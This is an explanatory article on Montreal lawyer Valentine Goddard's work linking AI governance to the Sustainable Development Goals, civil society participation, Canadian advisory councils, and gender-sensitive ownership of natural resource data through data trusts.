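# Valentine Goddard on AI, the Sustainable Development Goals and social justice

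## Who is Valentine Goddard, and what are the goals she wants AI to serve?

Valentine Goddard is a Montreal lawyer, mediator and artist who works on how societies should govern artificial intelligence. In 2017 she founded the AI Impact Alliance (AIIA), an independent non-profit that she directs. In January 2018 she held the first AI on a Social Mission conference, part of a series that brings AI researchers together with charities and community groups. She wants governments to steer AI towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 aims that United Nations member states set for 2030. She also wants them to protect human rights and to give civil society, women and Indigenous peoples a real share in decisions about AI.

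She set out the core of this in early 2018 in an article for Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine. She wrote that AI could be human rights' "best advocate and its worst enemy". It could help the world reach the SDGs, or it could widen the gap between rich and poor and threaten democracy, as Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who gave the conference's keynote, had warned. She mentions that the conference took place the month before, and IVADO's event listing, *AI on a Social Mission*, gives its date as 25 January, so the article dates from February.

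Goddard's claim that AI may help or harm makes more sense as an argument about choice than as a forecast. Almost any outcome would fit the forecast, and the same system can do both, for example by improving a health service while enriching whoever owns it. Countries were racing to invest in AI, and Goddard asked whether their leaders would use it to support social, economic and cultural rights or would unintentionally feed inequality. If the answer depends on rules, it matters who writes them and how soon. Most of the article is therefore about rules, and it includes proposals from the conference for an oversight body and a certificate for ethical AI. It mentions the SDGs only once, near the top, right after human rights, as though the two were the same standard, which they are not.

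### The Sustainable Development Goals and the 2030 Agenda

The SDGs come from the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015 as resolution 70/1. The agenda contains 17 goals, from ending poverty to protecting life in the oceans, and a pledge to leave no one behind. The goals are divided into 169 targets, which statisticians track with more than 230 indicators. For example, one target under Goal 5, gender equality, concerns women in leadership, and one of its indicators is the share of seats that women hold in national parliaments. That share was 27.4 per cent in January 2026, 5.1 percentage points higher than in 2015, according to the UN's annual progress report, *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026).

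National statistical offices produce the underlying data, and international agencies combine them into regional and world averages, generally weighted by population. For 2026 the UN had enough data to calculate a trend for 139 of the 169 targets. Of those, 15 per cent (about 21 targets) are on track or already met, and 21 per cent show moderate progress. Another 32 per cent are advancing only marginally, 17 per cent have stagnated, and 15 per cent have fallen below their 2015 starting point.

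The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which publishes its own yearly assessment, reaches a similar conclusion. It expects the world to meet 16 per cent of the targets by the deadline, as the Daily Tribune reported in *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026). The network found that most member states still back the framework, but that a few, above all the United States, now actively oppose it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the SDGs as a common standard for AI, because many of the leading AI companies are American.

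Goddard relies on some of the goals more than others, though she seldom says which. AI Impact Alliance's *5th edition Program Overview* (2022), the programme for its November 2022 conference, invited papers on policies that would speed up SDG 5. The policy brief that grew out of the conference, *Gender Equality and the Environment in Digital Economies* (Goddard, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2023), calls for "SDG-oriented" AI, business models and governance, but doesn't cite any goal by number. The fear about rich and poor in Goddard's 2018 article fits the subject of SDG 10, reduced inequalities, though she doesn't spell out the link.

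This looseness is a problem because there are 169 targets, and the developers of almost any AI product can claim that it serves one of them. A crop-forecasting tool may serve the goal on hunger while doing nothing for the women who work the fields, or making their position worse. To test whether a project is SDG-oriented, somebody has to name the target in advance, choose the indicator and check whether the project harms progress on the other goals.

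Progress is poor on one of the two goals closest to her concerns and mixed on the other. The UN stated in a July press release, *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push* (2026), that none of the gender equality targets is on track. At the present pace, women would need more than fifty years to reach equal numbers in management. In 68 of the 78 countries with data, fewer than half of the women in farming households own farmland or hold secure rights to it. This gap matters a good deal for her later work on who owns data about natural resources.

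The evidence on inequality is mixed. In nearly 60 per cent of 112 countries, the incomes or spending of the poorest 40 per cent grew faster than the national average. But labour's share of world output slipped from 53.0 per cent in 2015 to 52.6 per cent in 2025, which tends to favour people who live off capital. If AI enriches its owners at the expense of workers, labour's share is one of the measures that should fall. It is too early to attribute the decline to AI, because the steepest fall came in 2023, at the peak of post-pandemic inflation, and wages have since begun to recover.

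The UN's account of why the world is falling short gives some reason for caution about whether AI could help close the gap. It lists conflict, debt, climate shocks, slower growth and a record 23.1 per cent drop in official development aid in 2025, on top of a yearly financing gap of about $4 trillion in developing countries. It doesn't list a shortage of AI. The UN does want governments to harness AI for development, but as one measure among many, and AI can be useful without being able to fund clinics or end wars by itself. According to AIIA's announcement, Bengio's 2022 keynote at AI on a Social Mission made a narrower and, I think, sounder case that health, education, the environment and social justice attract little private investment in AI, so governments have to fund the work if they want it done.

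Like Goddard, the UN's statisticians see both benefits and risks in AI. In the 2026 report they credit it with helping to classify satellite images, catch errors in surveys and make figures easier to find. They also warn that AI systems fill gaps in official data with numbers that look authoritative but are not, making people whom governments never counted properly even less visible. Countries without control over their own data, they say, risk becoming "consumers of systems built for someone else's priorities". These points concern how the world measures the SDGs more than how it achieves them, but the statisticians share Goddard's worry about who controls AI systems.

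The goals also expire in 2030. Discussion of what should follow them has begun, and a policy that ties AI to the SDGs will need a new basis within four years.

### Goals and rights

Governments promised to meet the 2030 Agenda's targets, but they have no legal duty to do so, and no court can enforce them. Human rights treaties, by contrast, bind the states that ratify them. Under the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, for example, those states must give rural women equal treatment in land reform and access to appropriate technology, and must report to a committee of experts on what they have done. SDG target 5.a also calls for reforms that give women equal rights to economic resources and access to land, but "in accordance with national laws", which gives a reluctant government wide discretion over how far to go.

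Others also move between the two, as Goddard does. Digital Watch, which follows digital policy, carries a text on gender equality that lists the women's convention separately from General Assembly outcomes such as the 2030 Agenda, then treats them all as parts of one "universal normative framework". That is a fair description of shared values, but it is less helpful to someone with a complaint.

Suppose a government uses an algorithm to decide who receives a welfare benefit. Coverage rises by a million people, and the country moves closer to its target on social protection. The algorithm also wrongly turns down one woman because her records are incomplete. The indicator will show the rise in coverage but not her wrongful refusal. She needs a reason for the refusal and somewhere to appeal, and she has a right to both. The pledge to leave no one behind covers her in spirit, but many countries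 still can't break their figures down finely enough to see who is missing.

Legal scholars and policy researchers were arguing for a rights-based approach to AI at about the time Goddard started writing. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018) recommends international human rights law as a universally accepted framework for judging and redressing harm from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) argued that basing the debate on rights rather than ethical principles brings more accountability and more obligations for states and companies. They were criticizing voluntary ethics codes, but their argument also applies to voluntary goals.

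Rights also have weaknesses here. Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI systems, so protection usually depends on a state passing and enforcing its own laws. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* therefore turns to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which do not bind companies either. Rights are also less useful than goals for helping a research funder choose which problem to work on next, because goals come with numerical targets and a deadline.

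Goddard's programme needs both the SDGs and the legal protections in her 2018 article. The SDGs give AI goals, while the protections, such as privacy and a right to explanation and appeal, limit what anyone may do to people in pursuing those goals. The two would conflict if a health project could save lives by using patients' data without their consent. Goddard asks whether governments may impose automatic consent for the sake of public health, but she leaves the question open, and the article offers no rule for such conflicts.

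### Law, mediation and art

Her working life before AI helps to explain why she asks such questions. The available information comes mostly from speaker biographies, which speakers tend to supply themselves. Her page for a 2019 machine-learning conference in Switzerland, AMLD's *Valentine Goddard*, lists practice in refugee, labour, social and administrative law, lobbying for better access to justice, and a period teaching comparative law in Japan. In these areas of legal practice, officials or employers make major decisions about people with little power, such as whether they may stay in the country or keep a benefit. Administrative law in particular concerns whether public bodies decide fairly and within their powers. A lawyer with this background will naturally want to know who audits an algorithm that grants or denies public services, and such audits were among the first things Goddard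 asked for in 2018.

She is also a certified mediator and a visual artist. An early biography for the Thrival Festival says she combines these skills with outreach work to support community development, a field in which she had worked for more than twenty years by 2018. She had also set up cultural mediation projects to teach people about human rights. At the conferences, she similarly puts people with different interests in small mixed groups and asks them to agree on something, and she reaches citizens through the organisations that already represent them. She later sat on Canadian advisory bodies and in UN expert groups.

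Goddard's background doesn't make her a specialist in machine learning or development economics, and she doesn't present herself as one. Her strength is in procedure, specifically who takes part and what recourse they have. Readers would have to look elsewhere to learn whether a given AI system would reduce poverty.

### The AI Impact Alliance and its changing purpose

AIIA dates its founding to 2017, but the author's note to Goddard's 2018 article introduces her only as head of the conference. By 2019, according to the AMLD biography, AIIA aimed to equip civil society organisations (non-profits, charities and community groups) with machine learning and push policy towards "ethical and sustainable" AI. *Valentine Goddard*, an undated profile on the documentary film-makers' site The D-Word, says AIIA works for an ethical and responsible implementation of AI through workshops and training that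 help organisations choose data strategies and avoid risks. Neither the biography nor the profile mentions the SDGs.

MUTEK Forum's *Valentine Goddard*, a biography for a Montreal digital arts event, states most clearly that the Sustainable Development Goals are AIIA's purpose. According to this biography, AIIA exists to promote responsible AI and to direct the technology "towards the achievement of Sustainable Development Goals". The text mentions an award she won in 2023, so it dates from that year or later.

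On its own "What we do" page, however, AI Impact Alliance describes a different mission: to ensure that artists are present in discussions of AI governance, and to study the legal and financial implications of generative AI for them. It co-designs responsible AI "with artists and cultural workers". The page does not mention the SDGs. It dates from 2024 or early 2025, since it refers to a strategic plan for 2024–25 and was online by April 2025. It is probably later than the MUTEK text, because that text credits an artists' coalition with over 1,000 members, while this page credits what looks like the same coalition with nearly 2,000 signatures.

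Events and money seem more likely to explain the difference than audience, since the arts event received the version about the SDGs rather than the one about artists. Generative AI had begun to threaten artists' incomes, and the Canada Council for the Arts was supporting AIIA's new centre on AI, art, law and society. The change was also less abrupt than the two mission statements suggest. Artists had been on the conference programme since 2018, and in 2019 AIIA used its Art Impact AI workshops to ask more than 250 artists across Canada what effect they wanted to have on AI. The newer page still mentions social justice and a counterweight to large technology companies' influence on public policy.

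Later sources describe AIIA similarly. In a 2025 submission on Canada's AI strategy, the Cultural Policy Hub names AIIA among its partners in research on AI and culture. Startupfest's biography *Valentine Goddard*, which was online in April 2026 but may have been written a year or two earlier, describes AIIA as an organisation that brings art-based approaches to the study of AI's social effects. It also doesn't mention the SDGs.

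Goddard's way of framing the problem has changed less than her organisation's mission. In Mozilla Foundation's *Algorithmic Frontiers explores the collision of art and algorithms*, she introduced *Algorithmic Frontiers*, her project on generative AI and the definition of art, by describing both fair and sustainable uses of the technology and its power to threaten culture and the foundations of democracy. She described the same hope and danger in 2018, but with a focus on the SDGs rather than culture.

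## Who does she think should decide how AI is governed?

Goddard would leave governments to make the laws on AI, but she wants citizens to have a say in what those laws protect, mostly through civil society organisations (CSOs). She explained in Policy Options that she held the first AI on a Social Mission conference to reach citizens through the community groups and non-profits that represent them. Her approach works only if those groups do speak for citizens and someone in government listens to them.

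### What participants proposed in 2018

The event sold out, with about 200 people attending. Goddard says the participants included 50 non-profits, as well as researchers in AI, data science, ethics and social innovation. If each non-profit sent one person, they made up about a quarter of the audience. IVADO advertised tickets at $40 to $400, so a small charity could afford at least the cheapest.

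Start-ups described how they used AI, for instance to make mental-health information easier to find, and panels discussed open data and the law. Small mixed groups then discussed AI's effects on society and suggested what to do. Goddard presents the results as participants' recommendations. She describes strong support, including a "loud and resounding consensus" on access to data, but reports no votes or dissenting views. The list is therefore her account, as organiser, of which ideas appealed to people who had chosen to attend.

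Participants wanted an independent public body to oversee AI, such as an ombudsman, a watchdog, an auditing bureau or something like a financial market authority. Its experts would audit systems that might one day decide who gets a public service. It would also hear complaints, look for recurring problems and recommend changes. The duties Goddard lists are mostly those of an ombudsman, who usually investigates and recommends, whereas a financial regulator can fine a firm or stop it from trading. If a housing agency's algorithm wrongly moved a family down the waiting list, an ombudsman could find the fault, discover it in forty other files and tell the agency to fix the system, but the agency could still refuse.

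The second proposal was an "Ethical AI" certificate for any application, tool or platform, similar to those companies earn for meeting International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. Participants wanted quick assessments, with a fast track for some categories for reasons of public good and safety. A similar certification now exists under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. The telecoms company TELUS is seeking it, according to roundtable notes from MPAC (2026), Ontario's property assessment corporation. But ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certified company can still release a harmful product. The 2018 idea was more ambitious and harder to carry out, because assessors would have to judge every product, and judge it again whenever its maker changed the model.

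Some participants suggested that a public body hold data in trust so that citizens and researchers could use it. For non-profits, they proposed data co-operatives, one per sector, that the communities would both own and use. A city's food banks, for example, could pool their records, share the cost of an analyst and find out which neighbourhoods they were missing. Each food bank would have a vote on who else could see the records, but the people who eat the food, whose lives the records describe, would have no vote unless the co-operative gave them one. Goddard returned to the question of who owns data in her 2022 workshop.

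Participants also wanted lawmakers to revisit informed consent and to regulate privacy, citizens' control over their data and psychological manipulation. Where an algorithm's predictions or instructions put human rights at stake, people would have a right to an explanation and an appeal. Goddard doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be, which would greatly affect what people could prove on appeal. A list of the factors that counted against an applicant may be enough to correct a mistake in her file. But to show that the system treats single mothers worse than other people, she would need an auditor to obtain figures on thousands of other applicants. The oversight body would therefore make the right to appeal much stronger.

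Two of the proposals concerned tax. Companies would get a tax break for working with other sectors, much as they do for research and development, and would pay tax on profitable uses of data. The revenue would fund public services and AI research for the public good. Legislators would have trouble defining a profitable use, because a grocer who uses sales records to plan stock also profits from data, and few people would want to tax that the same way as targeted advertising.

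### Putting a price on social value

Participants also supported a Social Impact Index, a rating of how much a company contributes to society, to guide investors and public funders. Companies would get help calculating their social return on investment (SROI) and including it in their financial reporting. SROI is the estimated money value of a project's social benefits divided by its cost.

In an invented example, a charity spends $100,000 on an AI tool that plans home visits to older people. Analysts estimate that the visits save $90,000 in hospital care and $60,000 in staff time, and they value the reduction in loneliness at $100,000. The benefits total $250,000, so the ratio of benefits to spending is 2.5 to 1.

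Loneliness has no market price, so the analysts have to find a substitute, such as the cost of joining a social club. The ratio depends heavily on which one they choose:

| Value placed on reduced loneliness | Total social value | SROI |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $250,000 | 2.5 to 1 |
| $40,000 | $190,000 | 1.9 to 1 |
| $0 | $150,000 | 1.5 to 1 |

The visits are the same in both estimates, but a rival project with a ratio of 2 to 1 would rank below the first estimate and above the second. If companies calculate their own ratios and public money depends on the result, they have a strong incentive to pick generous values.

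Goddard acknowledged part of this problem in an interview with RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm. She said that SROI standards vary between sectors and markets but that the measure can help to track progress. That is reasonable for one organisation that uses the same values every year, but an index would compare companies across sectors, where differences in method matter most. She also suggested assessing the social impact of AI systems continually. Governments could make this compulsory, but here too companies would have to agree with stakeholders on what to measure.

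More oddly, the 2018 article suggests that governments could use algorithms to work out a company's rating and whether it deserves public funding. A company that lost a grant this way would want an explanation and a chance to appeal, just like a citizen refused a service.

### The case for civil society organisations

Goddard made her fullest case for bringing CSOs into AI development in the RBC Borealis interview, during the pandemic. She argued that they add different perspectives, noting that seven in ten employees of socially focused non-profits are women. She also said they can spot new social problems early, perhaps before the harm spreads. In her view, they can help collect relevant, high-quality data, and their involvement may increase public trust and speed up responsible adoption. She appealed to academic research for the last two points but didn't name any.

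Early warning is the most persuasive of these benefits. A tenants' advice centre may see ten people in a month whom the same screening software has turned down, while the software's developer sees only ten more rejections. The staffing figure is weaker evidence because it covers only sex, and it doesn't show that those women reflect the communities they serve or that managers send them to meetings with AI companies. The argument from trust carries a risk. Goddard also expects CSOs to tell their communities about AI's benefits, and a company could value them for that while ignoring their warnings.

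Research on participation gives her some support, along with reasons for caution. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a "right to AI", meaning that communities should help to shape and govern the systems that affect them. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. At the bottom, officials manipulate the public or try to "cure" it of its opinions. On the middle rungs, they inform, consult or placate people while keeping control, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens share or hold power only near the top. According to research the paper cites, AI developers rarely go beyond informing and consulting.

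On this ladder, the 2018 conference was consultation at best, because the government did not have to act on its recommendations. A data co-operative would rank near the top, since its members would own the data. An oversight body that can only make recommendations would rank lower than its name suggests.

Mushkani and colleagues favour participation but concede that projects struggle to define fair representation in mixed communities and to reconcile conflicting values in one system. Involving CSOs does not remove either difficulty. A women's shelter may want officials to hold as little data about its residents as possible, while an anti-poverty group, which also represents vulnerable people, wants detailed figures to prove that need is rising. Many citizens belong to no such group, and few elect the leaders who speak on their behalf.

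Canada's government had difficulty reaching a cross-section of the public through open workshops. In 2021 the Public Awareness Working Group, which advised the Advisory Council on AI, held 19 online workshops that anyone could join. They drew 437 people, 149 of them secondary school students. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the group acknowledged that the adult participants were more likely than other Canadians to have been to university, and regretted having left out Indigenous consultation. An open invitation attracts people with several free hours and some confidence about the subject. Local groups can seek out people who wouldn't sign up, which is an argument for Goddard's approach. The Working Group recommended grants to local organisations and a ten-year plan to pay for translation, internet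 access and visits to communities.

Goddard wants to counter tokenism with longer-term work. She told RBC Borealis that businesses increasingly want to join "AI for Good" projects, but that these are often "one-offs", and she called for "a more sustainable approach". She said CSOs would probably need more funding as they learn to use AI, but that money was not the only issue.

Lasting funding would help. A charity with its own analyst and a three-year budget can read a technical assessment, notice when a company ignores its advice, and leave if that continues. It will be slower to leave if the company pays the analyst. Public money would be safer, and a tax on data like the one proposed in 2018 might supply it, although participants intended that tax for public services and research. Funding doesn't settle whom a charity speaks for, so CSOs would also have to show how they consulted their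 members and report where those members disagreed.

### Who advises the Canadian government?

*What we do* presents the resource centre for the arts at AI Impact Alliance, Goddard's organisation, as a counterweight to the influence of "tech giants" on public policy. This implies that companies reach policymakers more easily than groups like hers do. Canada's choice of AI advisers in 2025 and 2026 allows only a partial test of this, because anyone can count seats on a public body but not private meetings.

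The government set up the Advisory Council on AI in 2019. In March 2025 it recast the council "with a stronger industry focus", according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (2025), adding executives from the AI companies Cohere and AltaML, the retailer Canadian Tire and the consulting firm CGI. A separate group of researchers would advise on safety. By May 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Member biographies* listed 11 council members. Five came from companies, five from research institutes and one, Natiea Vinson, from the First Nations Technology Council.

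The AI Strategy Task Force, which the government appointed in September 2025 for a 30-day "national sprint", was broader. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28 members. Judging by their job titles, 12 worked for or advised companies or investment firms, two headed business advocacy groups and one was chief executive of a start-up programme. Together, these 15 made up just over half the members. Vinson and a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees were also members, but the government assigned both to education and skills. Nobody from a union or community group worked on adoption, commercialisation or investment, the themes closest to the decisions that Goddard wants CSOs to share.

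In an open letter at the end of October, a coalition of non-profit leaders called the task force "industry-dominated". They asked for a Civil Society and Communities Council to sit alongside it, as Future of Good reported in *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. They also wanted ongoing engagement instead of one-off surveys, and a test of how each recommendation would affect communities, workers, the environment and accountability. Their demands are close to Goddard's, though Future of Good doesn't name her or AIIA among the signatories.

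More than 160 organisations, academics and advocates rejected the 30-day consultation altogether in a separate letter, according to OpenMedia's *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*. OpenMedia, a digital rights group that signed the letter, complained that officials had asked almost nothing about AI's harms and risks. Artists had a similar complaint the following July. Many panellists at an event summarised by the Cultural Policy Hub (2026) felt that policymakers relied on isolated surveys and highly selective roundtables.

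The government did create a new council in October 2026, but of a different kind. Its 13 members have a mandate to advise on faster adoption, "national champions" and sovereign infrastructure, as well as on safety and democracy (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They include investors, a former bank chief, a McKinsey adviser, a specialist in AI governance and Bengio. None of the posts Riehl lists in *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026) is in a community group, a union or an Indigenous organisation. Prime Minister Mark Carney will "play an active role" in setting the agenda, so the advisers have access to him (Karadeglija, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory*, 2026). The older Advisory Council continues, and Vinson is a member.

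The record of formal seats supports AIIA's complaint, and the balance moved further towards business and technical experts within a year. The record is weaker evidence about influence, since ministers do not have to follow their advisers, and a government that wants companies to adopt AI will naturally ask companies what is stopping them. Not every member of the task force argued for speed, either. Taylor Owen's research centre, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, warned in its final report that Canadians' low trust in AI made effective governance imperative. But experts on the risks of AI can't represent the people who bear those risks, and the new council includes none of those people.

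### Did Goddard sit on the Advisory Council?

AI Impact Alliance (AIIA) calls her a member of the "Canada AI Advisory Council", and MUTEK Forum and Startupfest say almost the same, but none of the three biographies gives dates. If she did serve on it, she once had some of the access that AIIA says civil society lacks. She was not among the 11 members on the government's list in May 2026, so any biography that still called her a member then was out of date or wrong.

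She may have been a member of the council before March 2025, but this is unconfirmed. The MUTEK text dates from 2023 or later and AIIA's from 2024 or early 2025, so both could describe a seat she lost when the government recast the council that March. A membership list from before then would show whether she held one.

She may instead have meant the council's Public Awareness Working Group, but the evidence is against it. The group's 2022 report does not list her as a member for 2020–22, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Public Awareness Working Group* has no biography of her. The report mentions AIIA only once, as an example of a "civil society-led" initiative that Canada could promote abroad. It also urges the Advisory Council to publish summaries of its meetings, which would have made it easier to see who attended.

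## How does she connect gender equality, the environment and ownership of data?

Participants at Goddard's first conference wanted communities to own and use their data together. She returned to data ownership in an online workshop on farming, fishing, energy and mining, held on 16 November 2022, the opening morning of that year's AI on a Social Mission. She chaired the workshop with Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University in Macau. They hoped to launch a working group that would write guidelines for a "gender-sensitive module" in national and international AI policy (UNU, 2022). According to the conference programme, they also wanted money for a permanent secretariat. AI Impact Alliance later wrote that Goddard chaired an international expert group on the subject "in 2021 and 2022", though both announcements describe the November 2022 session as the kick-off.

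Goddard and Fournier-Tombs wrote the 2023 policy brief *Gender Equality and the Environment in Digital Economies* with six others. It makes eleven recommendations to inform such modules but doesn't include a draft of one. They describe the process behind the brief as an inclusive dialogue led by civil society. However, six of the eight signed as members of universities or research institutes, one for a consulting firm, and only Goddard for a civil society organisation. They don't mention how many people attended the workshop or whether anyone disagreed.

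### From land to data

The brief starts from the fact that in many cultures women look after the land, water and fuel on which their communities depend, yet few of them own the land. AI turns knowledge of these resources into data. A tool that forecasts harvests, for example, needs years of records of what people planted, when it rained and how much they picked. Goddard and colleagues call natural resource data, which covers things like crops, fish, water and minerals and how people use them, "a highly valuable commodity in its own right". Historically, they argue, whoever controlled technology and resources had power. If a few people hold the data, they will have power too, and the old inequalities will carry over into the digital economy.

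The authors also object that women are largely absent from the AI value chain, the steps and organisations through which people fund, build and use an AI system. Women therefore have little influence on what a tool measures or where it is placed. In many rural communities, women have to travel a long way to use farm tools, and a developer who doesn't know this may put a new AI device just as far from their homes.

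The step from land to data most needs defending because, unlike a field, the same rainfall records can be copied and used by any number of people at once. Data gives its holder power over others mainly when they can't get it or can't use it, for instance when one company has gathered records from 50,000 farms and only that company can analyse them. The brief cites UN and World Bank work on data monopolies in support of this risk, but gives no case from farming or fishing. To show how much is at stake, it quotes a market research firm's forecast that the market for AI in agriculture will be worth $4.7 billion in 2028, but this doesn't measure what a farmer's own records are worth.

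### Who counts as a farmer?

The brief is more persuasive on how women come to be missing from the data. It argues that if a survey collects data by household and treats only men as farmers, funders and investors will plan for men's needs.

Suppose that a man and a woman both farm in each of 100 households, and that a survey asks every household to name its farmer. All 100 name the man. A funder then pays for 40 subscriptions to a crop-forecasting service and draws the recipients at random from the survey's list. In these invented numbers, the last column gives the average result if the list had included everyone who farms:

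| | People who farm | Farmers on the list | Subscriptions they get | Subscriptions with a full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Women | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Some of the men will share the forecasts with their wives, so the women may gain something. But the accounts, and the harvest records that build up in them, are in the men's names. If the men grow maize for sale while the women grow beans and vegetables, the developer will hear mostly about maize and improve the service for maize. An auditor would find no bias in the draw, because everyone on the list had the same chance. Since the list has no women on it, even a rule that reserved half the subscriptions for women would fail.

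Survey designers can avoid this mistake. *How much of the labor in African agriculture is provided by women?* (Palacios-Lopez, Christiaensen and Kilic, 2017) uses national surveys from six African countries that identified which household members worked on each plot. In five of the six, interviewers also asked how long each person had spent planting, weeding and harvesting there. This takes longer than asking for one name, but it shows that governments can count women farmers. Goddard and her co-authors also suggest tracking which crops use agricultural AI, to find out who controls both the produce and the data.

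### The eleven recommendations

The brief proposes three areas of action and ends with a separate list of recommendations, in no order of priority. It doesn't match the list to the areas, but most of the items fit one of them fairly well:

| Area of action | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| "Solution-Design-Responsibility Loop" (who takes part in designing AI and who answers for it) | Question fixed definitions, such as that of a farmer; involve several disciplines in AI design; build in Indigenous AI and data protocols; monitor gender gaps in decision-making and ownership; offer accessible training and creative outreach; invest in civic engagement and AI literacy |
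| Resource ownership and SDG-oriented governance | Explore new business models for sharing resource data; help women own this data and get the technology to collect it; give CSOs more support and better access to AI and data |
| Foreign policy and climate security | Set up working groups across ministries to study AI's effects on women and set targets; assess the environmental, social and governance (ESG) aspects of AI as a whole |

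The request on behalf of CSOs repeats Goddard's earlier case for funding. Most of the other items are about what governments should look into, more than what they should do. The authors want "concrete targets" for gender balance but don't propose any, so a ministry could choose an easy one. For example, it could aim for 40 per cent of the people trained on a farming app to be women, and meet that target while a single company kept all the data.

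The third area has the least evidence. Goddard and her co-authors warn that AI strategies will deepen global inequality and endanger every country's national security if they ignore gender in natural resources. They cite a UN Women analysis that found little attention to gender in the negotiations at COP26, the 2021 UN climate summit. The analysis supports their complaint about the negotiators, but it doesn't show that the neglect makes countries less safe. They also assert, without citing a source, that women's small share of natural resources is linked to their small share of AI, and that this link puts women at greater risk.

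### Indigenous protocols and the FAIR and CARE principles

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about their people, lands and knowledge. The brief proposes putting this right into practice through protocols, or agreed rules of conduct, for every stage of an AI project, from choosing the team and preparing the data to designing the algorithm and assessing its effects. These rules include mutual accountability, shared benefits and a refusal to let outsiders extract data and leave. The brief lists truthfulness, respect for life and all generations, reciprocity and lasting relationships as an example of a matriarchal approach.

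They add that each Indigenous group will have its own approach, so developers need local knowledge before they expand a system to other places. This makes the protocols harder to use than a single standard. Suppose a company wants to map where people in two communities gather medicinal plants. One community might allow the map if its own members keep it, while the other might not want anyone to write the locations down. After agreeing on rules with the first community, the company would have to start again with the second.

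In the brief, Goddard and her co-authors also criticise two existing sets of data principles, FAIR and CARE, for not explicitly considering gender, although both refer to broader ideas of equity and ethics. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE, which concerns Indigenous data governance, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

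The objection has some force. The survey of 100 households could be easy to find, open to all and ready for reuse, and still leave out every woman. A community could have full authority over its data but let only men exercise it. Adding the word "gender" to the principles might prompt someone to ask who is missing from the survey, though it wouldn't correct the survey itself.

The brief calls for women to own natural resource data and for Indigenous peoples to control their data collectively, but it doesn't settle what should happen when these aims conflict. They fit together where women already hold authority over land and knowledge, as in the matriarchal models it recommends. Elsewhere, if a woman wanted to share her own fishing records with researchers but her community's council had decided against it, somebody would have to choose between her ownership and the community's sovereignty.

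### How would a data trust work?

The brief's main proposal for sharing control is the data trust. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2025) explains that people or groups pool their resources in such a trust, and an independent trustee manages them for the members' benefit. Goddard had already examined the idea in a 2022 study of the legal and social feasibility of a trust for fisheries data on the Saint Lawrence River. The brief cites this study to support the claim that a data trust can unite people with opposing interests by giving them a common goal and clear conditions for using the data.

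Quebec law has a suitable form, the social utility trust. *The Social Utility Trust* (2023), a guide from TIESS, a Quebec organisation that supports the social economy, explains how to create one. The founders, called settlors, choose a purpose in the public interest, transfer data to the trust and appoint the first trustees. They write the purpose and the rules into a deed, which they and the trustees sign before a notary. The trustees then decide who may use the data, according to criteria set in advance.

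Suppose several fishing crews, a processing company and an Indigenous community on the Saint Lawrence all keep records of catches, and guard them because they reveal the best places to fish. They agree that the trust's purpose will be to keep fish stocks healthy for the communities that live off them. When a biologist asks for the records to find out where young fish are disappearing, the trustees give her the catches without the names of the boats. They refuse a fish buyer who wants the records to see which crews are desperate to sell.

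Fisheries look like a good case for a trust. TIESS recommends trusts for personal or commercially sensitive data, and for organisations that usually compete or work alone. It also warns that a trust is complicated to set up and may not be worth the trouble for other data, which in fisheries would include water temperatures.

The founders can't easily change the deed, because only a court can approve an amendment. That protects the fishers from trustees who might later want to sell the data. But a deed written around the SDGs could have an outdated purpose after 2030. The founders would do better to state in it the result they want, such as healthy fish stocks.

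A trust is also an odd way to make women owners, since the people who contribute data transfer it, or their rights to it, to the trust. What women get in return depends on the deed, which might reserve places for them among the trustees, or include the workers who clean and sell the fish in decisions as well as the crews. A social utility trust isn't an obvious source of income either, because profit can't be its main purpose. Goddard and her co-authors accept that trusts for natural resources need new business models, but they don't describe one.

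Quebec has at least one working example outside fisheries. Culturepédia, a partnership that pools data on arts and culture, got its first five trustees in February 2023. AI Impact Alliance has since planned research on data trusts for artists and ways to share the profits when AI systems use their work.

### Do the farming figures hold up?

Some of the brief's figures are wrong or garbled, and they overstate women's share of farm work. It states that in Africa "60% to 80% of women produce food" and that women make up 70 per cent of the agricultural workforce. It cites a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), but FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture* (2011) puts women at about half the agricultural labour force in sub-Saharan Africa. The brief correctly reports the average for all developing countries as 43 per cent.

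The range of 60 to 80 per cent is much older. A World Bank blog post traces it to a 1972 text from the UN Economic Commission for Africa, which estimated women's share of the continent's farm labour. Palacios-Lopez and colleagues found no documentation behind that estimate. In their own data, women supplied 40 per cent of crop labour, ranging from 24 per cent in Niger to 56 per cent in Uganda. The brief wants surveys to count women properly, but when they do, the results contradict the brief. People also still repeat a related claim, that women produce 60 to 80 per cent of the world's food, which the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *What does it mean to be a woman farmer in 2026?* (2026) calls a myth.

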